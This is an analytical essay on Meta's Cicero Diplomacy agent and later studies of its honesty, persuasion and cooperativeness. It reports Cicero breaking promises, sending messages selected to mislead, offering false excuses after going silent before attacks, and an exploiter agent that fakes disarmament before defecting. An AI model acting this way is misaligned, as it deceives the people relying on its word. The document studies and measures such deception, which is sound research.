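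Suppose Cicero, as Austria, is about to attack Venice. "I'm coming for Venice" would make Italy defend it, so the value filter tends to remove that draft. The correspondence filter tends to remove "I won't attack Venice". The messages that get through are about something else, such as what to do about Turkey. Each can be sincere, although Cicero has selected it partly for its effect on what Italy will do.

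*A (Dis-)information Theory of Revealed and Unrevealed Preferences* cites Cicero as a case in which strategic hiding of information emerged without an explicit model of the opponent. Both parts of this description seem wrong, because Cicero's developers built the value filter specifically to stop it from revealing too much, and Cicero predicts the moves of every other player.

Cicero can also say nothing. A separate model, trained on when people write to each other, decides whether Cicero should send a message, based on the position and the conversation but not on Cicero's intent. The team added two rules to make Cicero more talkative. In the first two years of the game, Cicero tries to write to every player at the start of each turn. After that, it tries to write to a player if its initial plan has the two of them helping each other's units or attacking the same opponent. In these later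 years, no rule prompts Cicero to write to a player it plans to attack, though the separate model may still lead it to do so, or it may answer if the other player writes first.

### How long a sincere message stays sincere

Because Cicero replans with every message, a promise to Italy with four minutes left reflects only its plan at that moment. If Germany then offers something better, Cicero can change its plan, and it doesn't have to write to Italy again. The model that decides when to write doesn't receive the intent as input, so it can't detect that an earlier promise no longer holds. If Cicero does write again, the message will be based on the new plan, but the value filter may well remove an honest warning.

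In one test game, Cicero, playing Austria, suggested that Italy move an army from Apulia to Venice, and Italy agreed. Cicero then wrote that it was not a fan of the move to Venice. Italy, played by one of the researchers, protested that the move had been Cicero's idea. Brown and colleagues present this as a failure of the filters. It also shows why an agent's messages can contradict each other even if each one matches its plan at the time.

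In the blitz games, Cicero's conversations ran on separate machines that worked independently, while another machine updated its orders. A message from one player didn't interrupt a reply Cicero was writing to another, so messages could be slightly out of date, as Brown and colleagues acknowledge. Because the planning involves random sampling, the machines could presumably also reach different plans for the same turn. Cicero might then tell England one thing and Germany another, with each message matching the plan on the machine that wrote it. The supplement doesn't report how often this happened.

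Cicero's promises about later turns are even harder to call sincere, because its planner only chooses orders for the current turn. The intent also includes actions for the next turn, but these come from a model that imitates people, because the team wanted to save time and considered the future too uncertain to be worth planning. Early in one of Meta's sample games, Italy says it will need Cicero's help in 1902, the following year, and Cicero answers that it is happy to help. The planner hadn't decided this. The answer reflects what a person would probably say and do next. Calling it insincere would suggest that Cicero planned to let Italy down, when it had no plan either way. Alliances and non-aggression pacts consist largely of promises like this.

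Other statements aren't based on a plan. An intent contains only the orders of the sender and the recipient, so it can't keep Cicero truthful about what Turkey said, why Cicero attacked last year, or who Cicero is. The nonsense filters catch some of these errors, and the team also blocked about 100 words and phrases that tended to appear in invented remarks, such as "timezone" and "previous game". These measures reduce false statements but don't check whether the messages that get through are true.

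### What it costs Cicero to break its word

When Cicero chooses its orders, the small weight λ that it gives to human habit puts a price on breaking a promise. To find that price, let u be the expected value of keeping or breaking the promise, and τ the probability of each under the anchor policy. Cicero breaks the promise if

u(break) + λ log τ(break) > u(keep) + λ log τ(keep)

Moving the values to one side and the logarithms to the other gives

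u(break) − u(keep) > λ log(τ(keep)/τ(break))

The left side is what Cicero gains by breaking its word, and the right side is the penalty for doing so. With λ = 0.003 and natural logarithms, the penalty depends on how people usually play, as follows.

| People who would keep the promise | People who would break it | Price in expected score |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 10% | 0.007 |
| 99% | 1% | 0.014 |
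| 99.9% | 0.1% | 0.021 |

An average player scores 0.143 on this scale, where the maximum is 1, so the penalty for a broken promise in the first row is about a twentieth of an average score. If the betrayal were ten times rarer among people, the penalty would rise by only another 0.007. The first-row penalty is also about equal to the value filter's threshold of 0.007, the smallest difference in value for which the team thought a message worth filtering.

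Measured in supply centres, the gain needed for Cicero to break a promise is small. Suppose Cicero and five other powers hold five centres each and the seventh holds four. Cicero then has 25/166 of the points, or 15.1%. If it takes one centre from another five-centre power and nothing else changes, its share rises to 36/168, or 21.4%, a gain of 0.064. If 90% of people would keep the promise, Cicero breaks it once doing so raises its chance of finishing with the extra centre by about 10 percentage points. If 99% would keep it, the threshold is about 22 points.

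Even this overstates the effect of the promise itself, because people often leave a neighbour alone without having promised anything. Suppose that 60% of players would have stayed in Trieste before the conversation and 90% would after promising to. The penalty for attacking rises from 0.001 to 0.007, so the promise adds a little over half a percentage point of expected score. The prediction also comes from records of real players, so the more often they broke such promises, the smaller the penalty for Cicero when it does the same.

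After the first turn, a promise affects Cicero's choices mostly through what people will do in response. The first turn may be an exception. Brown and colleagues multiplied their λ values by ten on that turn to make the openings more varied and human. If this included Cicero's choice of its own orders, as their explanation suggests, the first-turn penalty would be ten times higher.

### Meta's case for an honest Cicero

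Bakhtin and colleagues wrote that they had controlled Cicero's dialogue so that it would be "largely honest and helpful to its speaking partners". Mike Lewis, one of the team, went further on Twitter, saying that the agent was "designed to never intentionally backstab" because all its messages correspond to actions it currently plans to take. Meta also promoted a video about how honesty was one of Cicero's strengths as a player.

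Members of the team explained what they meant in a Reddit question-and-answer session on 8 December 2022. The MetaAI_Official account wrote that Cicero "does not intentionally lie" to mislead opponents, but that it doesn't always follow through on what it has discussed because it may change its plans. Andrew Goff, a three-time world champion who worked on Cicero, added that it only ever "lied" by accident. He said the team could inspect Cicero's internal workings and see that it meant its messages when it sent them and changed its plan later.

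The argument that Cicero doesn't lie intentionally starts from the premise that its messages express its current plan. This is largely true of promises about the current turn, apart from contradictions that the filters miss. It isn't true of promises about later turns or statements about anything other than orders. The next premise is that an intentional lie requires the speaker to make the message differ from the plan in order to mislead. That is a reasonable definition of an insincere promise, and Cicero has no component that invents false plans to tell people.

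Cicero could still be dishonest in the wider sense, because the value filter and the missing incentive to warn a victim both favour misleading people without saying anything insincere. Lewis's remark about backstabbing is even weaker. In Diplomacy, a stab is an attack on an ally, whatever the attacker intended when they made the alliance. Cicero calculates the value of such attacks and chooses them when it expects to gain, and it is hard to see what else an intentional stab by a program would be.

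There is also little evidence that sincerity made Cicero stronger. In simulations, Brown and colleagues removed its intents and all its filters. Its score against six agents that imitated people rose from 32.0% to 35.5%, which they attribute to it sending more messages. Against six copies of the normal Cicero, its score stayed at about an equal share. These opponents are poor judges of honesty, so the result doesn't show that sincerity is useless among people.

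### Park and colleagues' case against it

Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, examined transcripts of Cicero's games and reached the opposite conclusion. They call Cicero an expert liar that planned deception in advance, betrayed allies and told outright lies. They hold that a commitment is honest only if the speaker means it when making it and later keeps it, so even a sincere promise counts against Cicero if Cicero later broke it. Meta's team had openly said that Cicero broke promises, so part of the dispute is whether an honest agent may do that.

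Park and colleagues' most serious charge comes from game 438141, in which Cicero played France. Cicero and Germany decided to invade the North Sea. Cicero then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England believed this, Cicero told Germany they were ready to attack. Park and colleagues say Cicero never intended to keep its commitment to England. They argue that a change of mind can't explain the exchange, because Cicero approached England only after planning the attack with Germany.

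The promise may have been insincere, as it would clearly seem coming from a human player, but the order of the messages doesn't prove it. Cicero replans with every message, so it could have switched to defending England and back again. The machines that handled the two conversations could have had different plans. The promise was also conditional on an invasion, and if it referred to a later turn, the planner hadn't chosen any action for that turn. Or Cicero may have planned to invade, but the dialogue model wrote a reassurance that contradicted the plan, and the correspondence filter missed it.

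That last explanation is less innocent than it sounds, because a reassured England is easier to invade and the value filter would therefore give the faulty message a good score. Cicero can thus send a useful lie that no part of it planned. The language model produces a contradiction by mistake, one filter misses it, and the value filter keeps it because it scores well. The expert who reviewed the blocked messages found no useful contradictions among them, which suggests that this is rare, but five games of self-play are a small sample.

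In the same game, Cicero agreed with England on a demilitarized zone, an area that both promise to stay out of, and soon afterwards proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Park and colleagues classify this as betrayal. Their account is consistent with Cicero making the promise sincerely and later breaking it without telling England. We would expect this from an agent that replans constantly and loses so little by breaking its word.

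In another game, Cicero, playing Austria, attacked a human Russia despite their non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero said it had expected Russia to take guaranteed gains in Turkey and then stab Austria. This looks like another broken promise, though this one was meant to last several turns, and Cicero had never planned that far ahead.

Cicero's explanation in its reply to Russia may happen to be true, since Cicero does predict other players' attacks. But the dialogue model receives intended orders but not the reasons for them, and Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its ability to explain its actions. Cicero wrote an excuse that would be plausible from a person in its position. If the excuse was false, it belongs with the false statements, as does Cicero's claim to have been on the phone with a girlfriend, which Park and colleagues also cite.

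### What the transcripts can prove

A transcript can prove that Cicero broke a promise, but it doesn't record what Cicero planned when it wrote the message. Stored intents for the messages to England in game 438141 would help settle the main charge. Goff says the team could see such plans, but he was speaking about Cicero's play in general, before Park and colleagues published their examples, so his remark doesn't answer them.

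The public transcripts are also incomplete because they include only conversations with players who agreed to publication, according to *diplomacy cicero*, the documentation of the released code and data. Park and colleagues' reference to game 438141 lists dialogue with England, Germany and Russia. The conversations with Austria, Italy and Turkey are missing, so readers can't check whether one of those conversations changed Cicero's plans between its messages to England.

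Park and colleagues define deception without requiring intention, as the systematic inducement of false beliefs to achieve something other than the truth. They deliberately leave open whether AI systems have beliefs or goals. This definition is sensible for someone who has to deal with such a system, because England is no better off if the false reassurance came from a filter's mistake than if it was a deliberate lie. By this standard, Cicero could be deceptive without sending a single insincere message, because it selects messages by how people are likely to respond and often benefits when they believe something false.

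They also accuse Cicero of "premeditated deception" and of never having intended to keep its word, but these are claims about plans, and a definition that ignores plans can't support them. *We need to talk about Cicero*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, treats the deceptions as flagrant and asks how they arose despite the honesty measures. The broken promises need little explanation, since the measures never required Cicero to keep its word. An insincere promise would need one, but the transcripts don't establish that Cicero made such a promise on purpose.

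Meta's defence is strongest as the narrow claim that most of what Cicero said about its orders for the current turn probably matched its plan at the time. "Largely honest" suggests more than that to an ally, who wants to know whether Venice will be safe when the orders are revealed. Park's case has solid evidence of broken promises but not of deliberate lies. Park later told Missoula Current that Cicero had been "systematically deceiving the human players". Showing that deception is systematic requires counts as well as examples, and Wongkamjan and colleagues set out to collect them in two dozen games with people.

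## Promise-keeping and persuasion: how they are measured, and what 24 games with Cicero showed

To count broken promises, researchers have to compare thousands of messages with the orders that followed. Persuasion is harder to measure because they also need to know what a player would have done without the conversation. Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore asked people to enter their planned orders at the start of each turn, before anyone could send a message.

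Each of the 24 games had two to four people, and copies of Cicero took the other seats. People filled 69 seats and Cicero filled 99. A game took about three hours and usually had fourteen turns, with ten minutes of negotiation per turn. The people came from online Diplomacy forums and earned at least $70 per game. Unlike Cicero's opponents in the 2022 league, they knew that a machine was playing. They marked each message they sent as true, a lie or neutral, and each message they received as true or a lie. They also guessed which other players were machines.

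### From messages to moves

To compare messages with orders, the researchers trained a program to convert each message into abstract meaning representation, a format that sets out who is doing what to whom. The training data were 8,878 remarks from earlier human games that annotators had converted by hand. Half of these remarks contained no move ("Lemme think about your idea"), and only 598 described one completely. People often left out a unit or a location because both players could see the map.

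Once messages and orders are in a comparable form, the definitions are short. Let *a* be an action that player *i* promises player *j*, either by offering it or by agreeing to *j*'s request. If F(i) is the set of orders that *i* finally submits, then

broken commitment = 1 if *a* is not in F(i), and 0 if it is

For persuasion, let *a* be an action that *i* suggests to *j*. P(j) is the set of orders *j* entered before the talks, and F(j) is the set *j* finally submits. Then

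persuasion = 1 if *a* is in F(j) but not in P(j), and 0 otherwise

In the researchers' example, Germany has a fleet in the Skagerrak and plans to move it to the North Sea. England points out that Germany could take St Petersburg from Russia next turn if it had a fleet in Sweden, and offers to support the move there from Norway. Germany agrees. The two measures depend on what Germany then does and what it had already planned to do.

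| Germany's plan before the talks | Order Germany submits | Broken commitment by Germany? | Persuasion by England? |
|---|---|---|---|
| North Sea | Sweden | No | Yes |
| North Sea | Norway, attacking England | Yes | No |
| North Sea | Denmark, to defend against France | Yes | No |
| Sweden | Sweden | No | No |

England has made a promise too. If its fleet in Norway does anything other than support Germany, England has broken a commitment.

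Wongkamjan and colleagues call it deception when Germany breaks an agreement with England, whether to attack England or to defend itself at home, because England may have relied on the agreement. That is a broad use of the word, since Germany may have meant what it said. A count of broken commitments can therefore show how often Cicero's promises failed, but not whether they were sincere.

### How often Cicero broke its word

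| Sender | Recipient | Messages | Flagged as broken commitments | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cicero | People | 6,960 | 53 | 0.76% |
| Cicero | Cicero | 13,319 | 77 | 0.58% |
| People | Cicero | 5,151 | 63 | 1.2% |
| People | People | 2,276 | 35 | 1.5% |

By these figures, Cicero broke its word to people less often than people broke theirs to Cicero or to each other. This is the best available evidence that Cicero was not an unusually treacherous player, but it is weaker than the percentages make it seem.

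Part of the difference comes from how many messages Cicero sends. In conversations between a person and Cicero, the program flagged 53 messages from Cicero and 63 from people, a gap that could easily be chance. Cicero's rate per message looks much lower because it wrote 35% more messages. A player who sends "Good luck this turn!" after every promise would halve its rate of broken commitments per message without becoming more reliable.

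The follow-through rate, the share of its agreements that a player carries out, would be more useful to an ally. Calculating it requires the number of promises made, but Wongkamjan and colleagues divide broken promises by all messages. Cicero's 53 broken promises would be about 8% of its promises to people if one in ten of its messages to them contained a promise, and 38% if only one in fifty did.

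The flags are also unreliable. Experts checked 4,792 messages, agreed with 20 of the program's 39 flags, and found eight cases it had missed. Its precision (the share of flags that are correct) is therefore 0.51, and its recall (the share of real cases it flags) is 0.71. In one false alarm, Turkey asked Italy to retreat from Serbia to Budapest, and Italy replied, "I will do that if Serbia gets dislodged". The program read this as a promise to move to Serbia. It can also invent a move when someone just answers "Sure".

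If the program makes such mistakes equally often with people and with Cicero, about 27 of the 53 flags on Cicero are correct, and about 32 of the 63 on people. But people may well write more of the clipped, ambiguous messages that confuse it. If 70% of its flags on Cicero were correct and only 40% of those on people, Cicero's advantage would disappear, with rates of 0.53% for Cicero and 0.49% for people who were talking to it. The published check doesn't separate Cicero's messages from people's. It is reasonable to conclude that Cicero broke explicit promises about moves no more often than people did, but not that it was clearly more faithful.

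### What the count leaves out

The program looks for specific moves and compares each message only with the one before it. In one game, Turkey, played by Cicero, proposed an alliance, and the human Italy replied, "Of course!" Italy was deceiving Turkey, but the program missed it because no order could contradict "of course". In another game, Germany and France agreed over a long conversation to keep their armies away from their border, and Germany then decided to move into the Ruhr. The program missed this too, because the agreement was spread over too many messages.

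False promises about moves may also be a minority of the lies people tell. Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Should I Trust You?*, used keywords to sort 842 lies from twelve earlier games in which players had labelled their own messages. Only 286, about a third, contained words about moves, such as "support" or "attack". The others included false excuses, professions of friendship and pretended ignorance, and more than half fitted none of the categories. Sorting by keyword is crude, but a measure based on moves probably can't detect most lies.

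Cicero's behavior illustrates this weakness. Markus Zijlstra, the expert player who helped develop it, describes that behavior in an account published by Dharna and colleagues. When Cicero had decided to attack another player, it drafted messages that were honest about its intentions, but its value filter rejected them all as harmful to its prospects, so it sent nothing. It also sometimes stopped replying to an ally who had turned down its plan and suggested a worse one.

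On the next turn, Cicero often opened with an apology such as "Sorry, I didn't see your message in time". Zijlstra presumes that it learned this from human games, where people who have been silent tend to say such things. Players often forgave the move as an honest mistake and kept working with Cicero, which was now in a much better position. The trick became less effective if Cicero repeated it with the same person.

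If Cicero had made no promise about that move, none of this would count as a broken commitment. An agent trained to keep its count of broken commitments low could learn to promise less, go quiet before an attack and explain itself afterwards. Zijlstra gives no figures, so we don't know how common this was. But Zijlstra, who worked on the project, reports that Cicero benefited from false excuses while mostly telling the truth about its orders.

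### Lies told and lies suspected

Players could mark anything they considered deceptive, so their own labels cover more than moves. People marked 273 of their messages to Cicero as lies and 45 of their messages to each other. Wongkamjan and colleagues report these as 3.7% and 0.6%, but they divide both counts by all 7,395 messages that people sent. People sent more than twice as many messages to Cicero as to each other because Cicero held more of the seats. Dividing by the messages sent to each kind of recipient gives about 5.3% for Cicero and 2.0% for people. People therefore lied to Cicero at between two and three times the rate at which they lied to each other, rather than the six times implied by the reported percentages. The researchers suggest that people lied to Cicero more because they expected it not to hold a grudge.

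People also marked 14.4% of Cicero's messages as lies, compared with 7.1% of messages from other people, although the program had flagged fewer broken commitments from Cicero. The most obvious explanation is that people were wrong about Cicero, and they were certainly poor judges of each other. They marked 162 of the 2,276 messages between people as lies, but caught only five of the 45 real lies. Choosing 162 messages at random would have caught about three.

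But people may also have been reacting to real behavior that the count of broken commitments misses, such as a string of convenient apologies or a message that made no sense on the current board. This can't be checked against lie labels, because Cicero's messages have none. In a survey at the end, 45% of respondents agreed that human players had communicated transparently, while only 17% agreed that the machines had.

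The labels are also a problem, because senders and experts rarely agreed on which messages were lies. Of 1,611 messages that people sent in four of the games, the senders marked 75 as lies and the experts found 16, but only three messages were on both lists. We would expect some of this disagreement if people tell lies that don't show in their orders. But the experts also counted as lies some messages that the senders had marked as true. A human France agreed to keep out of Burgundy, marked the message as true and then moved into Burgundy. A human England wrote "Yeah I am holding London", marked it as true and then moved its army to Edinburgh. These look like promises that people meant when they wrote them and later broke, which is how Meta says Cicero behaves.

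Wongkamjan and colleagues also report that people could reliably identify Cicero. Players' F-score, which combines the share of their accusations that were correct with the share of the machines they found, rose from 0.58 after the first turn to 0.81 at the end of the game. People who had encountered Cicero before did better than newcomers.

This is less impressive than it sounds, because a typical person faced four Ciceros and only two people. Calling all six machines would be right two thirds of the time and miss none, for an F-score of 0.80. If the researchers computed the score in the usual way, with Cicero as the target, then by the end people were doing about as well as someone who called every player a machine. The rise over the game suggests that they learned something or became more willing to make accusations. Only 29% of respondents agreed that they could identify all the machines.

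### Offers that are too good to be true

Comparing promises with orders can't help a player decide whether to believe a promise when it is made. In their 2025 paper, Wongkamjan and colleagues therefore built CTRL-D, a detector that uses Cicero's value function to assess an offer before anyone moves.

Suppose Austria asks Italy to send its army away from Venice and promises to attack Turkey in return. CTRL-D computes three differences, where *u* is a player's expected score:

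- **Bait**, what Italy gains by accepting if Austria is honest: *u*(Italy accepts, Austria keeps its word) − *u*(Italy sticks to its own plan, Austria keeps its word), for Italy
- **Switch**, what Italy loses if it accepts and Austria betrays it: *u*(Italy accepts, Austria keeps its word) − *u*(Italy accepts, Austria betrays it), for Italy
- **Edge**, what Austria gains from Italy's acceptance if it is planning a betrayal: *u*(Italy accepts, Austria betrays it) − *u*(Italy sticks to its own plan, Austria betrays it), for Austria

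In an invented example, Italy can expect 0.20 if it accepts Austria's offer and Austria is honest, 0.15 if it ignores the offer and Austria does as promised anyway, and 0.08 if it accepts and Austria attacks. If Austria attacks, it can expect 0.22 if Italy has accepted and 0.16 if it hasn't. Bait is then 0.05 (0.20 − 0.15), so the offer is attractive to Italy. Switch is 0.12 (0.20 − 0.08), so believing the offer is dangerous. Edge is 0.06 (0.22 − 0.16), so Austria benefits if it lies and Italy believes it.

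A small neural network takes these three numbers, together with a numerical summary of the message's wording, and classifies the offer as deceptive or not. The team tested it on 1,000 messages from human games, 80 of which the senders had labelled as lies. CTRL-D flagged 20 messages, and 19 of them were lies, so its precision was 0.95. It missed the other 61 lies, for a recall of 0.24, although the researchers had said they wanted high recall so that people would stop and think about suspicious offers.

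The researchers also asked a small language model, Llama 3.1 8B, to judge the same messages. It flagged almost half of them, with a precision of 0.095. Since 8% of the messages were lies, that is hardly better than picking at random. CTRL-D also did better on Meta's much larger collection of games, where reviewers compared the flagged offers with the senders' later orders and confirmed 73% of them. That check tests for broken commitments rather than lies, so the two precisions don't measure quite the same thing.

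The comparison doesn't include a version of CTRL-D that sees only the wording, so it is unclear how much the three values contribute. Most of the missed lies were not about a specific move. When the team corrected the program's reading of the messages by hand, recall rose only to 0.30.

In the one false alarm, Germany advised Russia on how to attack Galicia and promised not to interfere. Germany could have gained in the short term by betraying Russia, but it kept its word. Bait, Switch and Edge measure how tempting a betrayal would be, so a detector built only on them would be most likely to flag honest players when they give up a gain to keep their word.

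### Who persuaded whom

In the 24 games, people and Cicero each suggested a move to the recipient in roughly 8% of their messages, but their suggestions succeeded at quite different rates.

| Persuader | Success with people | Success with Cicero |
|---|---|---|
| People | 21.1% | 8.6% |
| Cicero | 10.9% | 7.0% |

The program that identified persuasion had a precision of 0.81 and a recall of 0.72, better than the one that identified broken commitments. The comparison within each column is also reasonably fair, because the recipients are the same kind of player. People were about twice as good as Cicero at getting human players to change their orders.

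Cicero and the human players rarely got a person to change their orders. The rates imply that, over all 24 games, Cicero did so about 60 times and people about 40 times. A typical person faced four Ciceros and two other people, so each Cicero changed that person's orders about 0.2 times per game on average, and each of the other people about 0.3 times. Cicero made up some of the difference by writing more.

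Cicero's low success rate at persuasion may have causes other than weak arguments. Players knew there was a machine in the game and thought it lied a lot, so they may have ignored even its good suggestions. Cicero's design could also lower the rate, because it suggests moves that the other player was fairly likely to make anyway, and a move the player had already planned doesn't count as persuasion. The measure also excludes talking someone out of an attack, unless they adopt an alternative the speaker proposed.

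Other researchers have measured persuasion by attitude instead. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025), which describes a system for testing language models in the full game, has a model play France with four supply centres and every other power allied against it. The model's task is to get the other powers to improve their stated relationship with France in one round of talks. This measure can detect a change in attitude before it affects any move. But a power could declare itself friendlier and still attack, so a change in orders is the better test for an agent that needs allies.

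*Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (Li, Ng and colleagues, 2025) examines how players try to persuade rather than whether they succeed. It distinguishes eight tactics: discussing moves, giving reasons, sharing information about other players, building rapport, apologizing, paying compliments, reassuring, and sharing personal thoughts. The researchers first compared several language models' labels with their own on 128 messages and found moderate agreement. A language model then labelled the messages in 4,000 human games.

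All eight tactics were positively correlated with gaining supply centres during the year. Discussing moves had the strongest correlation, at 0.24, which accounts for about 6% of the variation in gains. But people who write more use more of every tactic. When Li and colleagues allowed for message length, discussing moves and building rapport were still associated with gains, compliments and apologies had no link, and reassurance, reasons and information about others were associated with slightly worse results. Even the positive links don't show that talking well wins centres, because a player with a good ally has moves to discuss, while one under attack from every neighbour has less to discuss and fewer people to talk to.

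The researchers then took 1,000 negotiations from these games and had three fairly small language models write the next message in place of a person. They calculated how often each model used each of eight tactics per sentence, on average, and measured how far these averages were from the human ones. Magistral, the largest of the three, came closest, and a version of Llama trained to imitate DeepSeek-R1's step-by-step reasoning was furthest away. All three offered less reassurance and shared fewer personal thoughts than people did. For example, a model would write "Let us continue to work together", while a person wrote "lol, as I said in the beginning, I expected nothing from you".

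Further training on 18,420 human messages, all sent during periods when the player was gaining centres, made the models slightly more like people, especially in their use of rapport, compliments and apologies. Of these, only rapport was associated with gaining centres after controlling for message length. None of the models played a game, so the study can't show whether sounding more human would have made them more persuasive. It also labels apologies without regard to whether they are true, so Cicero's "I didn't see your message in time" would count as humanlike.

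### Whether talking won the games

Cicero won 20 of the 24 games. It held 59% of the seats, so it would have won about 14 games if every seat had had an equal chance. Per seat, Cicero won 20% of the time and people won at most 6%. Cicero also finished with more centres on average than people did for all seven powers. The gap was largest for Austria (7.9 centres against 1.0) and smallest for Italy (4.1 against 3.9). Playing alongside other copies of itself may have helped Cicero coordinate.

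Cicero won far more than its share while persuading people half as often as they persuaded each other, which suggests that it won mainly through tactics. Wongkamjan and colleagues tested this more directly in 180 games played by seven copies of Cicero, three of which could send messages while the other four played in silence. In a third of the games, the three wrote normally. In another third, only their messages about game actions were delivered. In the rest, each message was replaced with a random one from an old game, matched by powers and year, so that it looked plausible but usually had nothing to do with the position.

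The researchers then estimated how many centres each kind of message and each starting power added. The best messages, those limited to game actions, added 0.2 centres compared with random ones (95% confidence interval −0.5 to 0.9). Playing France rather than Russia added 2.8 centres (95% confidence interval 2.0 to 3.6), about fourteen times as much.

This undermines the popular account that Cicero won through skilled negotiation and trickery, an account Wongkamjan and colleagues trace to newspaper reports from 2022. If Cicero's success depended on its messages, replacing them with irrelevant ones should have hurt its results. But the interval is wide enough to include a gain of 0.9 centres, which would be substantial given that the average player has just under five.

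Games among copies of Cicero also can't show how much its messages matter in games with people. The copies use the same networks to predict each other, so each already has a good idea of what the other will do, and they have little left to discuss. People are harder to predict and can't infer Cicero's habits from their own, so its messages could matter more with them. There was a hint of this in the 2022 league data, where Cicero's plans fitted its partners' plans better after talking than before. Its messages could also matter less with people, if they stop listening to a partner they think is a machine.

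Gu and colleagues used Cicero to advise people in twelve games. On every turn, their program randomly chose whether to show each person Cicero's suggested moves, its suggested messages, both or neither. People gained the most centres when they saw both. Seeing only the moves was associated with a slight gain, and seeing only the messages with worse results. Cicero's messages thus seemed useful only alongside its suggested moves. The effects were small, however, and people rarely used the messages as written. Novices accepted 6.3% of them and experienced players 3.4%, whereas novices accepted almost a third of the suggested moves.

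*SPIN-Bench* (2025), a set of tests of planning and social reasoning, found that adding negotiation to Diplomacy often had unexpected effects on language models that were otherwise strong planners, such as OpenAI's o1. It suggests that the conversation disrupted their plans. DeepSeek-R1 didn't get significantly worse, which the researchers attribute to its habit of making one-sided proposals and provoking conflict.

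The obvious experiment is to have Cicero play people with and without its full command of language. Wongkamjan and colleagues proposed a version in which Cicero could send people only information about moves. They planned five to ten games. Because the normal Cicero won 20 of 24 games, a sample that small could reveal only a very large effect.

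## Cooperativeness: scoring an agent for more than winning

A player can match Cicero's win rate by helping its allies or by ruining them. An agent is cooperative if it tends to seek and maintain arrangements that benefit others as well as itself. Researchers can observe only the effects of this tendency, so every cooperativeness score is a proxy for it. The choice of proxy can determine which agent ranks highest.

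### Four scores and three agents

A researcher could count at least four things:

- **Own result:** what the agent gets for itself.
- **Total result:** what everyone in the game gets, added together.
- **Partner's gain:** what the partner gets, minus what the partner would have had without the agent.
- **Result with strangers:** any of the above, in games with partners the agent has never met.

In an invented example, three agents each play a game with one partner, who would get 4 if the agent's seat stayed empty.

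| Agent | Own result | Partner's result | Total | Partner's gain | Total with a stranger |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raider | 8 | 1 | 9 | −3 | 7 |
| Planner | 6 | 6 | 12 | +2 | 5 |
| Giver | 2 | 8 | 10 | +4 | 10 |

Raider attacks its partner early. Planner, like DORA, learned by self-play and does well only with a partner who knows its plan. Giver agrees to whatever its partner asks for.

The agents rank in a different order on each of the four scores. Raider ranks first by its own result, followed by Planner and then Giver. Planner ranks first by total result, followed by Giver and then Raider. Giver ranks first by the partner's gain, followed by Planner and then Raider. Giver also ranks first with strangers, but there Raider is second and Planner is last.

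The partner's gain also depends on what "without the agent" means. If it means a typical person in the agent's seat, and that person would have left the partner with 7, every gain in the table falls by 3. The order stays the same, but Planner's partner is now 1 worse off than with a person. That change from gain to loss matters more than the order to anyone deciding whether an agent should take a person's place.

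Standard Diplomacy is poorly suited to these scores because the players share a fixed number of points, so whatever Cicero gained in the 2022 league, its opponents lost as a group. An individual ally may still have benefited from playing with Cicero, but only if other players did worse.

### Three hard cases

In the earlier alliance, A and B gain 1 each while C loses 2. A is cooperative towards B, who gains 1, but uncooperative towards B and C as a group, who lose 1 between them. Calling A cooperative therefore means little unless we specify towards whom.

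An agent like Giver raises a different problem. Hao, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Game-Theoretic Lens on LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, describe a player with mixed motives as one who maximizes

α × own payoff + (1 − α) × collective payoff

where α is 1 for a wholly selfish player and 0 for one that cares only about the group. We can apply this to the promise between Austria and Italy, where each gets 3 if both keep it, 1 if both break it, and a lone traitor gets 5 while its victim gets 0. Let the collective payoff be the average of the two.

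- If Italy keeps its promise, keeping is worth 3 to Austria and breaking is worth 5α + 2.5(1 − α), or 2.5 + 2.5α. Austria keeps its word if α is below 0.2.
- If Italy breaks its promise, keeping is worth 2.5(1 − α) and breaking is worth 1. Austria keeps its word if α is below 0.6.

So an Austria unselfish enough to be loyal to a loyal Italy is also loyal to an Italy that it knows will betray it. This generosity gives Italy no reason to keep its side of the bargain. Maintaining an agreement with a selfish partner requires some sanctioning, which means punishing a player in later turns for breaking an agreement.

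The third case is an agent that cooperates only while someone is watching and able to respond. Suppose Austria and Italy play the same game ten times, and both know that the tenth turn is the last. If both keep their promises throughout, each gets 30. If Austria breaks its promise on the last turn, it gets 32 and Italy gets 27. A score averaged over the game barely reflects this, because the total falls only from 60 to 59 and Austria has still kept 90% of its promises. But the last turn reveals more about Austria than the other nine together, since it was the only one on which Italy couldn't retaliate later.

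### Welfare Diplomacy, a version without a winner

*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the rules of Diplomacy so that all the players can do well at once. The map and the moves are the same, but each winter a power earns points equal to its supply centres minus its units. A power with five centres earns nothing that year if it has five units, but four points if it has only one. The game ends after a fixed number of years and has no winner; each player tries to collect as many points as possible.

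Disarming therefore benefits a power, but it leaves its centres undefended. The researchers prove that general disarmament can be an equilibrium on a simplified board with at least six players. Each player takes one neutral centre, everyone disbands their units in an agreed year, and if one player cheats, the others seize its centres. Disarming earlier is better for everyone but takes more coordination, because a cheat has time to rebuild and the others must be able to punish it together. The plan fails if they disarm two years before the game ends, because a cheat can seize undefended centres before the others can retaliate.

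Mukobi and colleagues score a group using Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' results instead of adding them. They take the seventh root of the product to put it on the same scale as one player's points per year. If all seven powers earn 3 points a year, the average and the Nash score are both 3. If one power earns 15 and the others earn 1 each, the average is still 3, but the Nash score is only about 1.5. This partly addresses the problem of an ally who helps to crush a third player, because the score drops when some powers prosper while others get almost nothing.

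The researchers tested six language models, with each model playing all seven powers in five ten-year games. The best possible score is about 4.8, which requires the powers to divide the 34 centres almost equally and disband every unit in the first year. GPT-4 scored highest. Claude 2.0 also did better than a policy that moved at random, but many of the other models did not.

GPT-4 earned its score playing with six copies of itself, much as Planner does best with a partner who knows its plan. The researchers then replaced one copy with an exploiter. It played like the others at first, then switched to a policy trained for conquest in standard Diplomacy once the others had ten or fewer units in total or three years had passed. It went back to disarming and collecting points when it held more than ten centres or only two years remained.

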